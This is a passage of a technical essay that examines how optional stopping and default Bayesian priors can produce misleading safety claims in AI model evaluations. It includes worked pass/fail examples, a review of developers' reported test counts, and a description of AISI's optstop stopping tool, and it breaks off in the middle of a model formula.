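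An evaluator can avoid this by using Beta(1/2, 1/2) under every stopping rule. The prior then behaves like a type I prior, because the posterior no longer depends on the stopping rule and the odds are right on average over that prior. But Jeffreys' reason for choosing Beta(1/2, 1/2) no longer applies, so the evaluator needs another reason to think that this average is relevant.

Few people seem to hold the beliefs that a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior represents. It gives rates within one percentage point of 0 or 100% about ten times as much probability as rates between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald turned this into a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is in one of the extreme ranges and loses 100 cents if it is in the middle one. The bet has a positive expected gain under the prior, but most of the Bayesians they asked said they wouldn't take it, even though they were willing to use the prior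 in tests. In a safety test, it may be sensible to give failure rates near zero a high probability, but this prior gives rates near 100% exactly the same probability.

### Comparing two models

An A/B comparison produces a two-by-two table of passes and failures for the old and new models. The usual null hypothesis is that both models have the same failure rate. That shared rate looks like a nuisance parameter, because the developer only wants to know whether the new model is worse. Strong calibration for the shared rate would be very useful, because the odds would then be equally trustworthy whether the models fail on 1% of prompts or 20%.

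De Heide and Grünwald know of no type 0 prior for the failure rate. The 1/σ prior works because a change of units turns measurements with one standard deviation into measurements with another. Pass/fail data have no equivalent, because swapping the labels can turn a failure rate of 5% into 95% but not into 10%.

The common default for such tables is a set of Bayes factors that Gunel and Dickey developed in 1974 and Jamil and colleagues later recommended to psychologists. It has four versions, whose priors differ according to what the researcher fixes in advance: nothing, the total number of observations, the size of each group, or the totals of both rows and columns. A developer who plans 500 prompts for each model has fixed the group sizes. A developer who adds prompts after seeing the results hasn't fixed them, but none of the other versions describes that design either.

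In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, an earlier version of their article, De Heide and Grünwald (2018) tested these Bayes factors on imaginary surveys of men's and women's voting preferences. Under the null hypothesis, half of each sex preferred the Democrats. Under the alternative, 45% of men and 55% of women did. They used the prior for designs that fix nothing because it conflicts least with optional stopping. The reported odds roughly matched the real ones when every survey had 100 men and 100 women, but not when they used optional stopping.

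They then ran smaller surveys of 25 men and 25 women, with a Democratic share of 70% in both groups under the null and of 65% and 75% under the alternative. The reported odds were wrong even at a fixed sample size, though they still rose in line with the real odds, and with optional stopping they lost that relationship too. When the true percentages were drawn from the prior instead, the odds were right with and without optional stopping, as the calibration theorem implies. Priors for the other designs gave similar results, so the problem doesn't come from choosing the wrong version of the prior.

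Gunel and Dickey had a subjective interpretation in mind, under which the posterior doesn't depend on the design. But the analyst must then treat the planned sample size as information and adjust the prior odds for it. Users of default tests normally start at 1 to 1 in both fixed and open-ended designs, so they aren't following this interpretation.

### Which default tests survive

De Heide and Grünwald assess whether four default tests, and Bayes factors with fully subjective priors, keep prior calibration, strong calibration and frequentist error control under optional stopping.

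| Test | Prior calibration | Strong calibration | Frequentist error control |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Holds formally, but means little for a default prior | Holds for σ, fails for the effect size | Holds |
| Comparison of several group means (ANOVA) | Holds formally, but means little for a default prior | Holds for the overall mean and σ, fails for the effect size | Holds |
| Regression | Fails | Holds for the overall mean and σ, fails for the effects | Holds |
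| Two-by-two and larger tables of counts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Any test with a proper, fully subjective prior | Holds | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The tests of means and the regression test keep their error guarantee because the only unknown quantities in their null hypotheses are a mean or a standard deviation with a type 0 prior. This guarantee doesn't make the posterior odds correct at a given effect size. The test for tables of counts fails in every column, and it is the only one of the four designed for the pass/fail data of a safety comparison.

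De Heide and Grünwald also discuss a simulation study of the t-test by Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues, in which researchers took at least 20 observations and then stopped when the odds reached a set level in either direction. With a level of 7 to 1, they missed effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations less than 4% of the time, and they needed considerably fewer observations on average than with a standard t-test. This is an advantage of optional stopping, but de Heide and Grünwald warn against assuming that the same is true for tables of counts, which have no type 0 priors.

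### Forced conclusions

Improper priors cause a more dramatic problem when the parameter of interest has one. Armitage gave the classic example. An experimenter takes measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and gives their unknown mean a flat prior, with the same height along the whole number line. After n measurements with average x̄, the posterior is a normal distribution around x̄, and 95% of it lies between

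x̄ − 1.96/√n and x̄ + 1.96/√n.

Suppose the true mean is 0 and the experimenter keeps taking measurements until this interval excludes 0. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total of random numbers strays from its expected value, guarantees that this will eventually happen. The experimenter can therefore be certain, before taking any measurements, of ending up with 95% probability assigned to a range that doesn't contain the true mean.

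A proper prior limits how often an analyst can expect to be led to a chosen conclusion. Before any data arrive, the expected value of the posterior probability equals the prior probability, and no stopping rule with a fixed maximum changes that. Let p be the prior probability of a claim, and let f be the proportion of tests in which its posterior probability reaches k. Those tests alone contribute at least f × k to the average, so

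f ≤ p / k.

A claim that starts at 10% probability can reach 95% in at most 10.5% of tests. A flat prior on the whole number line gives no such protection, because its total is infinite and the analyst has no ordinary starting probability like that 10%. The argument for the 10.5% limit also relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability of them all together. Treating the flat prior as a probability distribution would break this rule, since every finite stretch of the line would have probability zero while the whole line had probability one.

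The limit f ≤ p / k is an average over the analyst's prior, which a regulator may not share. Suppose a developer uses a uniform prior for the failure rate and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 5%. The prior gives this claim a 5% probability, so the developer expects to reach 95% in at most 5.3% of tests. But if the model fails on exactly 5% of prompts, the claim is false, and a developer who never stops testing will still eventually become 95% sure of it, for the same reason as in Armitage's example. This case doesn't affect the developer's average, because the uniform prior gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 5%. A regulator might think that developers improve a model only until its failure rate is about 5%, and so expect many models to have rates just above that. That regulator may conclude that the developer was almost certain to reach 95% even if the claim was false.

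### What should a Bayesian method be tested against?

Defenders of Bayesian optional stopping object to any check that fixes the true value. Rouder had already made this argument against Sanborn and Hills, who in his view "evaluate and interpret Bayesian statistics as if they were frequentist statistics". Posterior odds are meant for someone who doesn't know the true value. If a researcher knew that the new fertilizer would produce either 1.0 metres or 1.3, the right alternative hypothesis would be 1.3, and the Cauchy prior would be a mistake. Fixing the mean at 1.3 in a simulation therefore means evaluating the odds with information the researcher didn't have.

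An analyst whose prior represents real uncertainty can fairly say "I don't know the true value", and de Heide and Grünwald accept that defence. However, Rouder recommended optional stopping to experimental psychologists in general, most of whom use default priors. Even the founders of subjective Bayesianism didn't expect an analyst's prior to be exact. Bruno de Finetti called any initial opinion "only vaguely acceptable" and thought it important to know how a small change in that opinion affects the answer. One way to find out is to fix the true value at several plausible points.

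*Worked-out examples of the adequacy of Bayesian optional stopping* (Tendeiro, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij, 2021) supports Rouder with mathematical derivations for the tests he had simulated. The derivations make prior calibration easier to understand, but de Heide and Grünwald dispute whether prior calibration is enough, not whether it holds for those tests.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a leading advocate of default Bayes factors, blames the prior rather than optional stopping. In *Optional stopping problems*, a forum thread for users of the statistics program JASP, he attributed the errors to misspecified models, which can cause "all sorts of statistical havoc" in any analysis. He doesn't think the problem is big in practice, because default priors make good predictions and usually give results close to those of plausible subjective priors.

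He is right about the cause, since the odds in the t-test simulation went wrong only when the true values didn't come from the prior. But a default prior is nearly always misspecified to some degree, and the simulation shows that optional stopping makes the resulting errors much larger. De Heide and Grünwald say that it would take substantial further study to find out how much this matters in practice. For safety tests, at least, default and plausible priors can give very different results. After 50 clean prompts, a uniform prior gave a Bayes factor of 241, but an evaluator who is sure that the rate is under 10% and considers all rates below that equally probable would get only 13.5.

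The philosopher Deborah Mayo criticizes Bayesian optional stopping from the frequentist side. On her error-statistical view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Armitage's experimenter has no such evidence, because the procedure was bound to produce an interval that excludes 0 even if the mean was 0. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* defends Bayes factors but agrees that frequentists must account for the stopping rule, and says that leaving it out when calculating error rates is "really no better than making up data".

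Mayo's objection is strongest against flat priors and against threshold claims about models near the limit, where continued testing alone can produce the desired conclusion. It is weaker against a Bayes factor with a single exact null hypothesis, because Ville's inequality already limits the error rate there. Her approach is also hard to apply in practice, because calculating the error rate requires knowing what the developer would have done if the results had been different, and an outsider often can't find that out.

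De Heide and Grünwald's standard is less strict than Mayo's. They require only that the odds remain reasonable when the true value differs slightly from what the prior suggests, not that strong calibration hold exactly for the parameter of interest. The default tests they simulated generally met this standard at a fixed sample size but failed it under optional stopping. They argue that this should concern subjective Bayesians too, because optional stopping makes the conclusion more sensitive to the choice of prior, even when the analyst believes in that prior.

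## How often does testing until the Bayes factor says "safe" mislead?

Suppose an old model fails on 1% of prompts, and a developer wants to show that a new model does no worse. A simple default test compares the hypothesis of "no regression", that the new model's failure rate is exactly 1%, with an alternative that puts a uniform prior on the rate from 0 to 100%. The developer stops and claims no regression as soon as the Bayes factor in favour of it reaches 10. For simplicity, assume that the prompts are independent and that the developer knows the old rate exactly.

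### Eleven clean prompts

Under "no regression", the probability of k failures in n prompts is C(n,k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of orders in which the failures can occur. Under the uniform prior, every number of failures from 0 to n is equally probable, so each has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives

Bayes factor for no regression = (n + 1) × C(n,k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

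In *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, Smithson (2019) derives the same formula for a fair coin, with one half in place of 0.01. With 0.01 and a clean run, the formula reduces to (n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.9 after ten prompts and 10.7 after eleven, so the developer can make the claim after 11 clean prompts.

Suppose the new model fails on 2% of prompts, twice as often as the old one. It still has an 80% chance (0.98¹¹) of passing all of the first 11 prompts. If it fails once in those 11, the developer can keep testing, and the Bayes factor reaches 10 at prompt 38 if there is no second failure. With two failures it reaches 10 at prompt 75, and with three at prompt 119. The table gives the chance that the developer has claimed no regression by each of these prompts, for four true failure rates. The claim is correct only in the 1% column.

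| Prompts so far | Failures allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 89.5% | 80.1% | 56.9% | 31.4% |
| 38 | 1 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 65.1% | 33.6% |
| 75 | 2 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 67.2% | 33.8% |
| 119 | 3 | 99.4% | 95.1% | 67.8% | 33.8% |

Even a model that fails ten times as often as the old one passes about a third of the time. The results in the 1% and 2% columns are also very close, so the test barely distinguishes a model as good as the old one from one that fails twice as often. This is because 11 clean prompts are only 1.12 times as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 2%. The Bayes factor reaches 10.7 only because the uniform prior gives most of its weight to much higher rates.

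With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 10.7 gives a 91% probability of no regression. If the only realistic alternative is a rate of 2%, the same 11 prompts give a 53% probability.

Other versions of the rule don't change much. A developer might also stop and admit a regression when the Bayes factor falls to 1/10, which happens immediately if the model fails on either of the first two prompts. Even then, a 2% model passes by prompt 75 in 91% of cases. A stricter rule that requires a Bayes factor of 30 takes 48 clean prompts, which a 2% model produces 38% of the time. Some researchers use a looser threshold of 3, which three clean prompts reach.

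### How much of the error comes from optional stopping?

A developer who planned exactly 11 prompts and looked at the results once would also have made the false claim 80% of the time. The early error therefore comes from the prior and the small sample. Optional stopping matters because it prevents later data from correcting the error. The next table shows what happens if the developer chooses the number of prompts beforehand and calculates the Bayes factor only at the end.

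| Planned prompts | Failures that give a Bayes factor of at least 10 | False claims if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 80.1% |
| 75 | 0 to 2 | 81.0% |
| 300 | 0 to 6 | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 4 to 17 | 29.5% |

A model that fails on 2% of prompts will fail about 20 times in 1,000 prompts, which is usually enough to block the safety claim. But if a developer is willing to run 1,000 prompts and stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 10, the false-claim rate is above 95%, because most of those tests end at prompt 11, before the failures that would have exposed the regression can occur.

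The last row of the table also shows a fault in the test. With 1,000 prompts, a result of fewer than four failures doesn't support the claim of "no regression", because so few failures don't fit a rate of exactly 1%. In a run with no failures, the Bayes factor rises to a peak of 37 at around 100 prompts and then falls, dropping below 10 at prompt 356 and below 1 at prompt 644. After 1,000 clean prompts, the odds are 23 to 1 against "no regression", even though the new model looks much safer than the old one. This happens because the alternative covers improvements as well as regressions. A developer who wants to show that a model is no worse should compare 1% only with higher rates, but a later calculation shows that this doesn't prevent the early false claims.

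These results are consistent with the theorem that posterior odds are calibrated on average over the prior. If the failure rate really came from the uniform prior, a run of 11 clean prompts would occur only 1 time in 12. With optional stopping, the share of such models that pass rises to 9.1% by prompt 38 and 9.3% by prompt 119, and Ville's inequality keeps it below 10% however long testing continues. But models with failure rates below 5%, which make up only 5% of the prior, produce 46% of its clean runs of 11. A real regression is much more likely to have a failure rate below 5% than one of 50%, so a regulator can learn very little from the 9.3% average about the models that developers actually submit, which is how strong calibration fails in a safety test.

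### The asymmetry between evidence for and against the null

An ordinary prior is continuous and gives some weight to rates right next to the null value. With such a prior, evidence for a true null hypothesis typically grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size, while evidence against a false one grows exponentially (*On Bayes factor functions*, 2025).

The square root appears because rates very close to the null fit the data almost as well as the null does. The data favor the null only because the alternative also gives weight to rates that the data rule out. The range of rates that fit the data narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the null's advantage grows in proportion to √n. If the null is false, each further batch of data multiplies the evidence against it by roughly the same factor.

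The table applies the formula to test results in which the observed failure rate is exactly 1% or exactly 2%.

| Prompts | Bayes factor for no regression, 1% observed | Bayes factor for no regression, 2% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 401 | about 1 in 350 trillion |

In the 1% column, ten times as many prompts make the Bayes factor a little over three times as large. In the 2% column, the evidence against the null eventually becomes overwhelming, but only after many prompts. After 1,000 prompts and 20 failures, twice as many as expected from the old model, the Bayes factor still slightly favours no regression. Yet the same results are 50 times as probable at a failure rate of 2% as at 1%, and the one-sided p-value is 0.003.

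Smithson calls such conflicts "Lindley cases", after Dennis Lindley, who described a similar conflict between Bayes factors and p-values in 1957. In Smithson's coin example, 524 heads in 985 tosses favour a fair coin by 3.3 to 1 over a uniform alternative. But the same tosses favour any single probability of heads between 51.1% and 55.3% over a fair coin by more than 3 to 1. As in Sanborn and Hills's example, the Bayes factor can strongly favour one hypothesis when both explain the data badly. These conflicts also occur when the null is true. Smithson puts the probability of one at about 13% in that case, for 5,000 measurements with a known standard deviation and a Bayes factor of 3 as the standard of evidence.

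Smithson advises looking at how well the data support a range of specific values. For a safety test, that would mean reporting the default Bayes factor along with comparisons of 1% with 2%, 3% and 5%. A reader who saw that 11 clean prompts favour 1% over 2% by only 1.12 to 1 would be unlikely to accept a claim of no regression.

The asymmetry is a long-run result and doesn't describe the start of a test for rare failures. While the model has no failures, the Bayes factor for no regression after n prompts is (n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ, which at first grows almost in proportion to n. It slows to the square-root rate only after the model has had time to fail repeatedly, and by then a developer who stops at a Bayes factor of 10 has usually finished testing.

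### Changing the prior

The next table keeps the null hypothesis at 1% and varies the alternative. The last column gives the chance that a model with a 2% failure rate reaches a Bayes factor of 10 without any failures. It leaves out passes that come after a failure.

| Alternative for the new model's failure rate | Bayes factor after 11 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for 10 | Chance of that run at a true rate of 2% |
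|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line from zero weight at 1% | 78 | 3 | 94% |
| Uniform from 1% to 100% | 12 | 9 | 83% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 10.7 | 11 | 80% |
| Jeffreys' prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 5.3 | Never (peak 7.6) | – |
| Uniform from 1% to 10% | 1.6 | 109 | 11% |
| Exactly 2% | 1.12 | 227 | 1% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 1.10 | Never (peak 1.2) | – |

Restricting the uniform prior to rates above 1% makes the Bayes factor after n clean prompts exactly n + 1. A very long clean run then no longer counts against the model, as it absurdly did before. But a false claim of safety becomes slightly easier to reach, because nine clean prompts are now enough.

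The prior at the top of the table is a nonlocal prior, which gives no weight to the null value and very little to values close to it. Some statisticians recommend such priors to correct the asymmetry. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013) describes the slow growth of evidence for a true null under ordinary priors as a serious deficiency, and proposes nonlocal priors because they make that evidence build up faster. This may suit a scientist who wants to confirm that an effect is absent, but here the null is the claim that a model is safe. Giving small regressions less weight makes that claim easier to support, and with the simplest nonlocal prior three clean prompts are enough.

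The Beta(1, 49) prior has the opposite effect. Its mean is 2%, and 63% of its weight is below 2%, so it concentrates on the rates that matter. The Bayes factor after n clean prompts is 0.99ⁿ × (49 + n)/49, which peaks at 1.2 after about 50 prompts and then falls. The developer needs roughly 5,700 prompts, with failures on about 1% of them, to reach a Bayes factor of 10. By then a 2% model would have failed about 114 times instead of 57, so it would almost never pass. But a new model that is exactly as good as the old one also needs roughly 5,700 prompts to pass.

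Comparing a failure rate of 1% directly with one of 2% takes fewer prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 740 prompts on average to reach a Bayes factor of 10, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of falsely declaring a 2% model safe to 10%. But the developer has to defend 2% as the smallest regression worth detecting, since a model that fails 1.3% of the time could still pass easily.

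Wagenmakers' point that the prior is to blame applies here too. But the choice of prior matters a lot, because the same 11 prompts can produce a Bayes factor anywhere between 1.1 and 78. A developer who reports "a Bayes factor of 10" without stating the alternative tells the reader almost nothing about the risk. A developer can see that the uniform prior is unsuitable without knowing the new model's true rate, because anyone worried about a regression from 1% will care far more about 2% and 3% than about 60%.

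### Threshold claims

A developer can instead skip the Bayes factor and report the posterior probability that the failure rate is below a limit. After n clean prompts, a uniform prior gives

P(rate below 1%) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

This reaches 95% after 298 prompts without a failure. With Jeffreys' Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which puts more weight on failure rates near zero, 191 are enough. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time passes 298 prompts in a row 5.0% of the time and 191 in a row 14.7% of the time. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the figures are 0.2% and 2.1%.

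These error rates are far lower than the 80% in the no-regression test because the prior odds differ, even though both tests can use a uniform prior. A uniform prior gives the claim "below 1%" a probability of only 1%, or odds of 99 to 1 against. Eleven clean prompts produce a Bayes factor of 12.7 in favour of the claim, but its posterior probability is still only 11%. The developer would lose nearly all of this protection by giving the two sides of the limit equal prior probability, with a uniform distribution within each. Then 17 clean prompts would be enough for a posterior probability of 95%, and a 2% model gets through 17 prompts 71% of the time.

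Safety engineers have made threshold claims of this sort for decades. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator offered to show the regulator statistically that the system would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence in that claim requires 4,602 demands without a failure. The total rises to 6,635 demands with one failure and 18,778 with nine.

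The corresponding frequentist test always requires one more prompt: 4,603 with no failures, 6,636 with one, and so on. This is because, under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is above the limit after k failures in n prompts equals the probability of k or fewer failures in n + 1 prompts when the rate is exactly at the limit. The latter is the p-value for k failures in n + 1 prompts. A Bayesian threshold claim with a uniform prior is therefore equivalent to the ordinary significance test with one fewer failure-free prompt, and repeated looks affect both in the same way.

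With a 1% limit on the failure rate and a required posterior probability of 95%, the developer can stop after 298 prompts with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two, or 772 with three. A model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts has a 5.0% chance of passing by the first of these points, 7.6% by the second, 9.4% by the third and 10.8% by the fourth. If the model fails on 1.1% of prompts, so that the claim is false, its chance of passing rises from 3.7% by the first point to 7.5% by the fourth.

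As with the 5% limit earlier, a developer who never gives up is certain to pass eventually if the true failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit. After a large number of prompts, n, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the observed failure rate, with a standard deviation of about √(0.01 × 0.99/n). The posterior probability of a rate below 1% reaches 95% when the observed rate is about 1.64 standard deviations below 1%. The typical error in the observed rate shrinks at the same rate as the standard deviation, so their ratio does not settle to zero. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the ratio swings ever further in both directions, up to about √(2 log log n), where log is the natural logarithm, so a downward swing eventually passes 1.64. The prior can't prevent this because its influence on the posterior mean fades in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the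 standard deviation.

This certainty matters little in practice, because log log n grows extremely slowly and no developer can test forever. It also disappears if the true rate is even slightly above the limit, because the observed rate then settles above 1% and the chance of a late pass becomes negligible. The more realistic danger is the gradual increase from 5% to 11% over a few hundred extra prompts.

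Littlewood and Wright also object to threshold claims for a reason that applies even without optional stopping. The posterior probability that the failure rate is below a limit is a poor guide to how the system will perform over its lifetime, because it doesn't reflect how far the rate might exceed the limit. They prefer to calculate the probability of no failures over a stated period of use. With a uniform prior, a model that has passed 298 prompts without a failure has only a 23% chance (299/1,299) of handling the next 1,000 without one. For a product that receives millions of requests, that figure may be more useful than the 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

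### Why the default t-test did so much better

Optional stopping with Bayes factors can have low error rates. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing With Bayes Factors* (2017), Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues found that t-tests with at least 20 observations and a stopping level of 7 wrongly accepted the null less than 4% of the time for effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more.

The same rule fails badly in the no-regression test. Suppose the developer puts a uniform prior from 0 to 100% on the failure rate, sends at least 20 prompts, and then stops when the Bayes factor reaches 7 or 1/7. A model that fails on 2% of prompts passes the test 67% of the time at prompt 20, 89% by prompt 31 and 93% by prompt 64.

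Going from 1% to 2% is a smaller effect than those behind the 4% figure, but this explains only a small part of the gap. When the failure rate is 1%, the result of a single prompt, scored as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, has a standard deviation of about 0.1. An increase of one percentage point is therefore only about 0.1 standard deviations. To match the smallest effect behind the 4% figure, the new model would have to fail on about 4% of prompts, and such a model still passes the test 73% of the time by prompt 64.

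The main reason is that the pass/fail test can accept the null sooner. For measurements with a known standard deviation and a standard normal prior, the Bayes factor for the null can't exceed √(n + 1), so a researcher needs at least 48 observations to reach 7, even if the average is exactly zero. The average then has a standard error of 0.14, so an effect of 0.3 usually shows. In the pass/fail test, seven clean prompts are enough for a Bayes factor of 7, and only the 20-prompt minimum delays the claim. In 20 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate fails 0.2 times on average and one with a 2% rate fails 0.4 times, so the most likely result for either is no failures.

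The default priors also differ in how well they suit the effects that matter. A standard Cauchy prior puts half its weight on effects within one standard deviation of the null, while the average failure rate under the uniform prior is 50%, almost five standard deviations from 1%.

A test can also accept the null too early when failures aren't rare. Kazin's *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) reports simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke in which a researcher tests whether a coin is fair, with a uniform prior for the alternative, and stops at a Bayes factor of 3 in either direction. When the coin landed heads 65% of the time, the researcher wrongly accepted that it was fair in about 40% of the runs. A shift from 50% to 65% is 0.3 standard deviations, the same as the smallest effect in the 4% result for the t-test. The low threshold is an important part of the explanation,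 because a Bayes factor of 3 for a fair coin is possible after only 14 tosses, whereas a Bayes factor of 7 takes at least 76.

Kruschke's own remedy was to stop when the estimate is precise enough. The researcher chooses a width for the 95% posterior interval, collects data until the interval is that narrow, and only then checks whether it supports the null. Kazin found that this avoids false rejections of a fair coin but leaves 62% of the tests inconclusive. Continuing until the interval is both narrow enough and clearly inside or outside an acceptable range reduced the inconclusive share to 2% and required a median of about 5% more data.

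This approach would make the no-regression test much slower. According to Kazin's planning formula, an interval one percentage point wide takes about 1,520 prompts if the failure rate is 1% and about 3,010 if it is 2%. When failures are rare, precision also depends on the results, because the interval shrinks faster during a run without failures. With a uniform prior, 298 prompts without a failure give an interval from 0 to 1%. Even so, the test would need at least 298 prompts instead of 11, and a model with a 2% failure rate has only a 0.2% chance of completing 298 prompts without a failure.

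## What stopping rules and priors do AI evaluators use?

AI evaluators usually fix the number of tries before a test starts and report a percentage or a count. Some now use Bayesian error bars, and at least one public tool, optstop, sets the stopping point during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop in August 2026. Like Kruschke's remedy, it stops when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not the model passes.

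### What evaluation reports contain

With a fixed budget, every item in a test gets the same number of tries. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), which introduces optstop, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each. At five tries per item, testing one model takes a million calls. A fixed budget rules out optional stopping within a run if the evaluator keeps to it. Readers can check this only if the evaluator published the plan beforehand.

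Many capability tests report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A task the model solves on 1% of attempts has a 26% chance of counting as solved at k = 30. A score of zero at pass@30 is stronger evidence than a score of zero on single attempts, but it often comes from very few tasks.

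*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) audits one safety claim from each of eight developers, using documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the claims included a count of zero and a denominator. The last column below shows the highest rate per unit that would still give a 5% chance of a zero count, if the units were independent draws from a larger set.

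| Model and result | What one unit is | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini, 0 of 10 | One attempt at a single task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0 of 4 | One reverse-engineering task, at pass@30 | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0 of 13 | One hacking challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% |

Four other claims had no denominator. Microsoft, for instance, reported a 0% self-harm defect rate for Phi-4-Mini without giving the number of prompts, and a reader can't tell whether 0% was an exact zero or a rounded figure. Singh found no qualifying document from the eighth developer, Mistral. The audit favoured the earliest document with a count and a zero or near-zero result, so it can't show how common these practices are.

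None of the seven claims is a Bayes factor or relies on one to justify a release. Singh took only one claim from each developer, so Bayes factors could still appear elsewhere in the developers' reports. On this evidence, the errors calculated earlier for default Bayes factors, which statisticians recommend for A/B tests, are a warning about mistakes that evaluators may not yet have made. But a plain count can mislead in a similar way if the developer would have kept testing after a failure.

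Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from frontier developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It was in the model card for Claude 2, an older model, where Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. That would put the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, between 0.2% and 1.2%.

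Third-party evaluations don't necessarily fill these gaps. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention them only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

### Bayesian error bars

The usual error bar for a failure rate relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. If the observed rate in n prompts is p, the 95% interval is

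p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

After a clean run, p is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though ten clean prompts had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two replacements for small tests. One is the Wilson interval, a frequentist method that gives 0 to 27.8% for 0 failures in 10 prompts. The other is Bayesian and starts from the uniform prior, also written Beta(1, 1). After s failures in n prompts the posterior is

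Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s),

and the middle 95% of it is the credible interval. For 0 failures in 10 prompts, it runs from 0.2% to 28.5%.

In simulations with 100 prompts, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Bayesian and Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian interval uses, so prior calibration guarantees that interval a good result. They varied the distribution in further simulations, but those results are also only averages. With 100 prompts, the lowest possible Bayesian interval starts at 0.025%, so the Bayesian interval never contains the true rate of a model that fails less often than that. This error is on the cautious side, because it makes a very safe model look slightly worse than it is.

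AISI's own analysis package deals with the separate problem of grouped test results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated tries within items, items within subjects, and subjects within larger domains. Its models estimate all the levels together. The estimate for a subject with few results also uses data from the other subjects, which moves it towards the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It makes estimates more stable when each evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, which is common when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In a safety test, however, if a model fails often in one category of harm and hardly ever in the rest, partial pooling makes the bad category look better than its own results suggest.

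HiBayES requires the analyst to specify a prior, and Luettgau and colleagues list this choice among the method's degrees of freedom. They compare statistical models using information criteria rather than Bayes factors. These criteria estimate how well a model would predict new data. They also criticize the way developers compare a single score with a safety threshold. If the limit on a dangerous-capability test is 25%, a score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%. They argue that the decision should depend on the probability that the true rate is over the limit.

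*Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces pass@k with a posterior from a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and recommends sampling until the credible intervals reach a width chosen beforehand. The package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is frequentist but uses some Bayesian intervals, and it does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. NIST, the US standards agency, compared simple averages with regression models for grouped data and found that well-specified models give similar accuracy estimates and measure the uncertainty more efficiently. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes Bayesian versions of these models as "largely absent" from AI evaluation.

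### How optstop decides when to stop

HiBayES analyses results after an evaluator has collected them, whereas optstop determines when to stop collecting. Optstop can stop repeating a single item, and it can end the whole test for a grouping, such as one model on one task. At each level it calculates a credible interval for the success rate, 97% by default, and applies two rules.

- **Precision:** stop when the interval is narrower than a set width. The standard setting is 0.05, or five percentage points.
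- **Stabilization:** stop when the interval has practically ceased to shrink. The tool fits a straight line to the recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero.

If neither rule stops the test early, it runs to its full budget. A test that ends by stabilization can have an interval much wider than five points, so reports need to give both the estimate and the final interval width.

The tool measures successes, which count as failures in a test of dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that a single rare success can be exactly what such a test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. It also makes the stabilization rule five times stricter.

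Optstop applies this caution only at the low end of the scale because, Pilditch argues, occasional failures matter less once a model can clearly do a task. But many refusal tests, including Anthropic's, score a harmless response as a success. When harms are rare, the model's score is then near the top of the scale, where optstop applies no extra caution. To get that caution for rare harms, an evaluator has to score harmful responses as 1 and harmless ones as 0.

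### The two priors in optstop

For a grouping, optstop uses a hierarchical model on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)) and 50% becomes zero. The log-odds of item i are

μ + σzᵢ,

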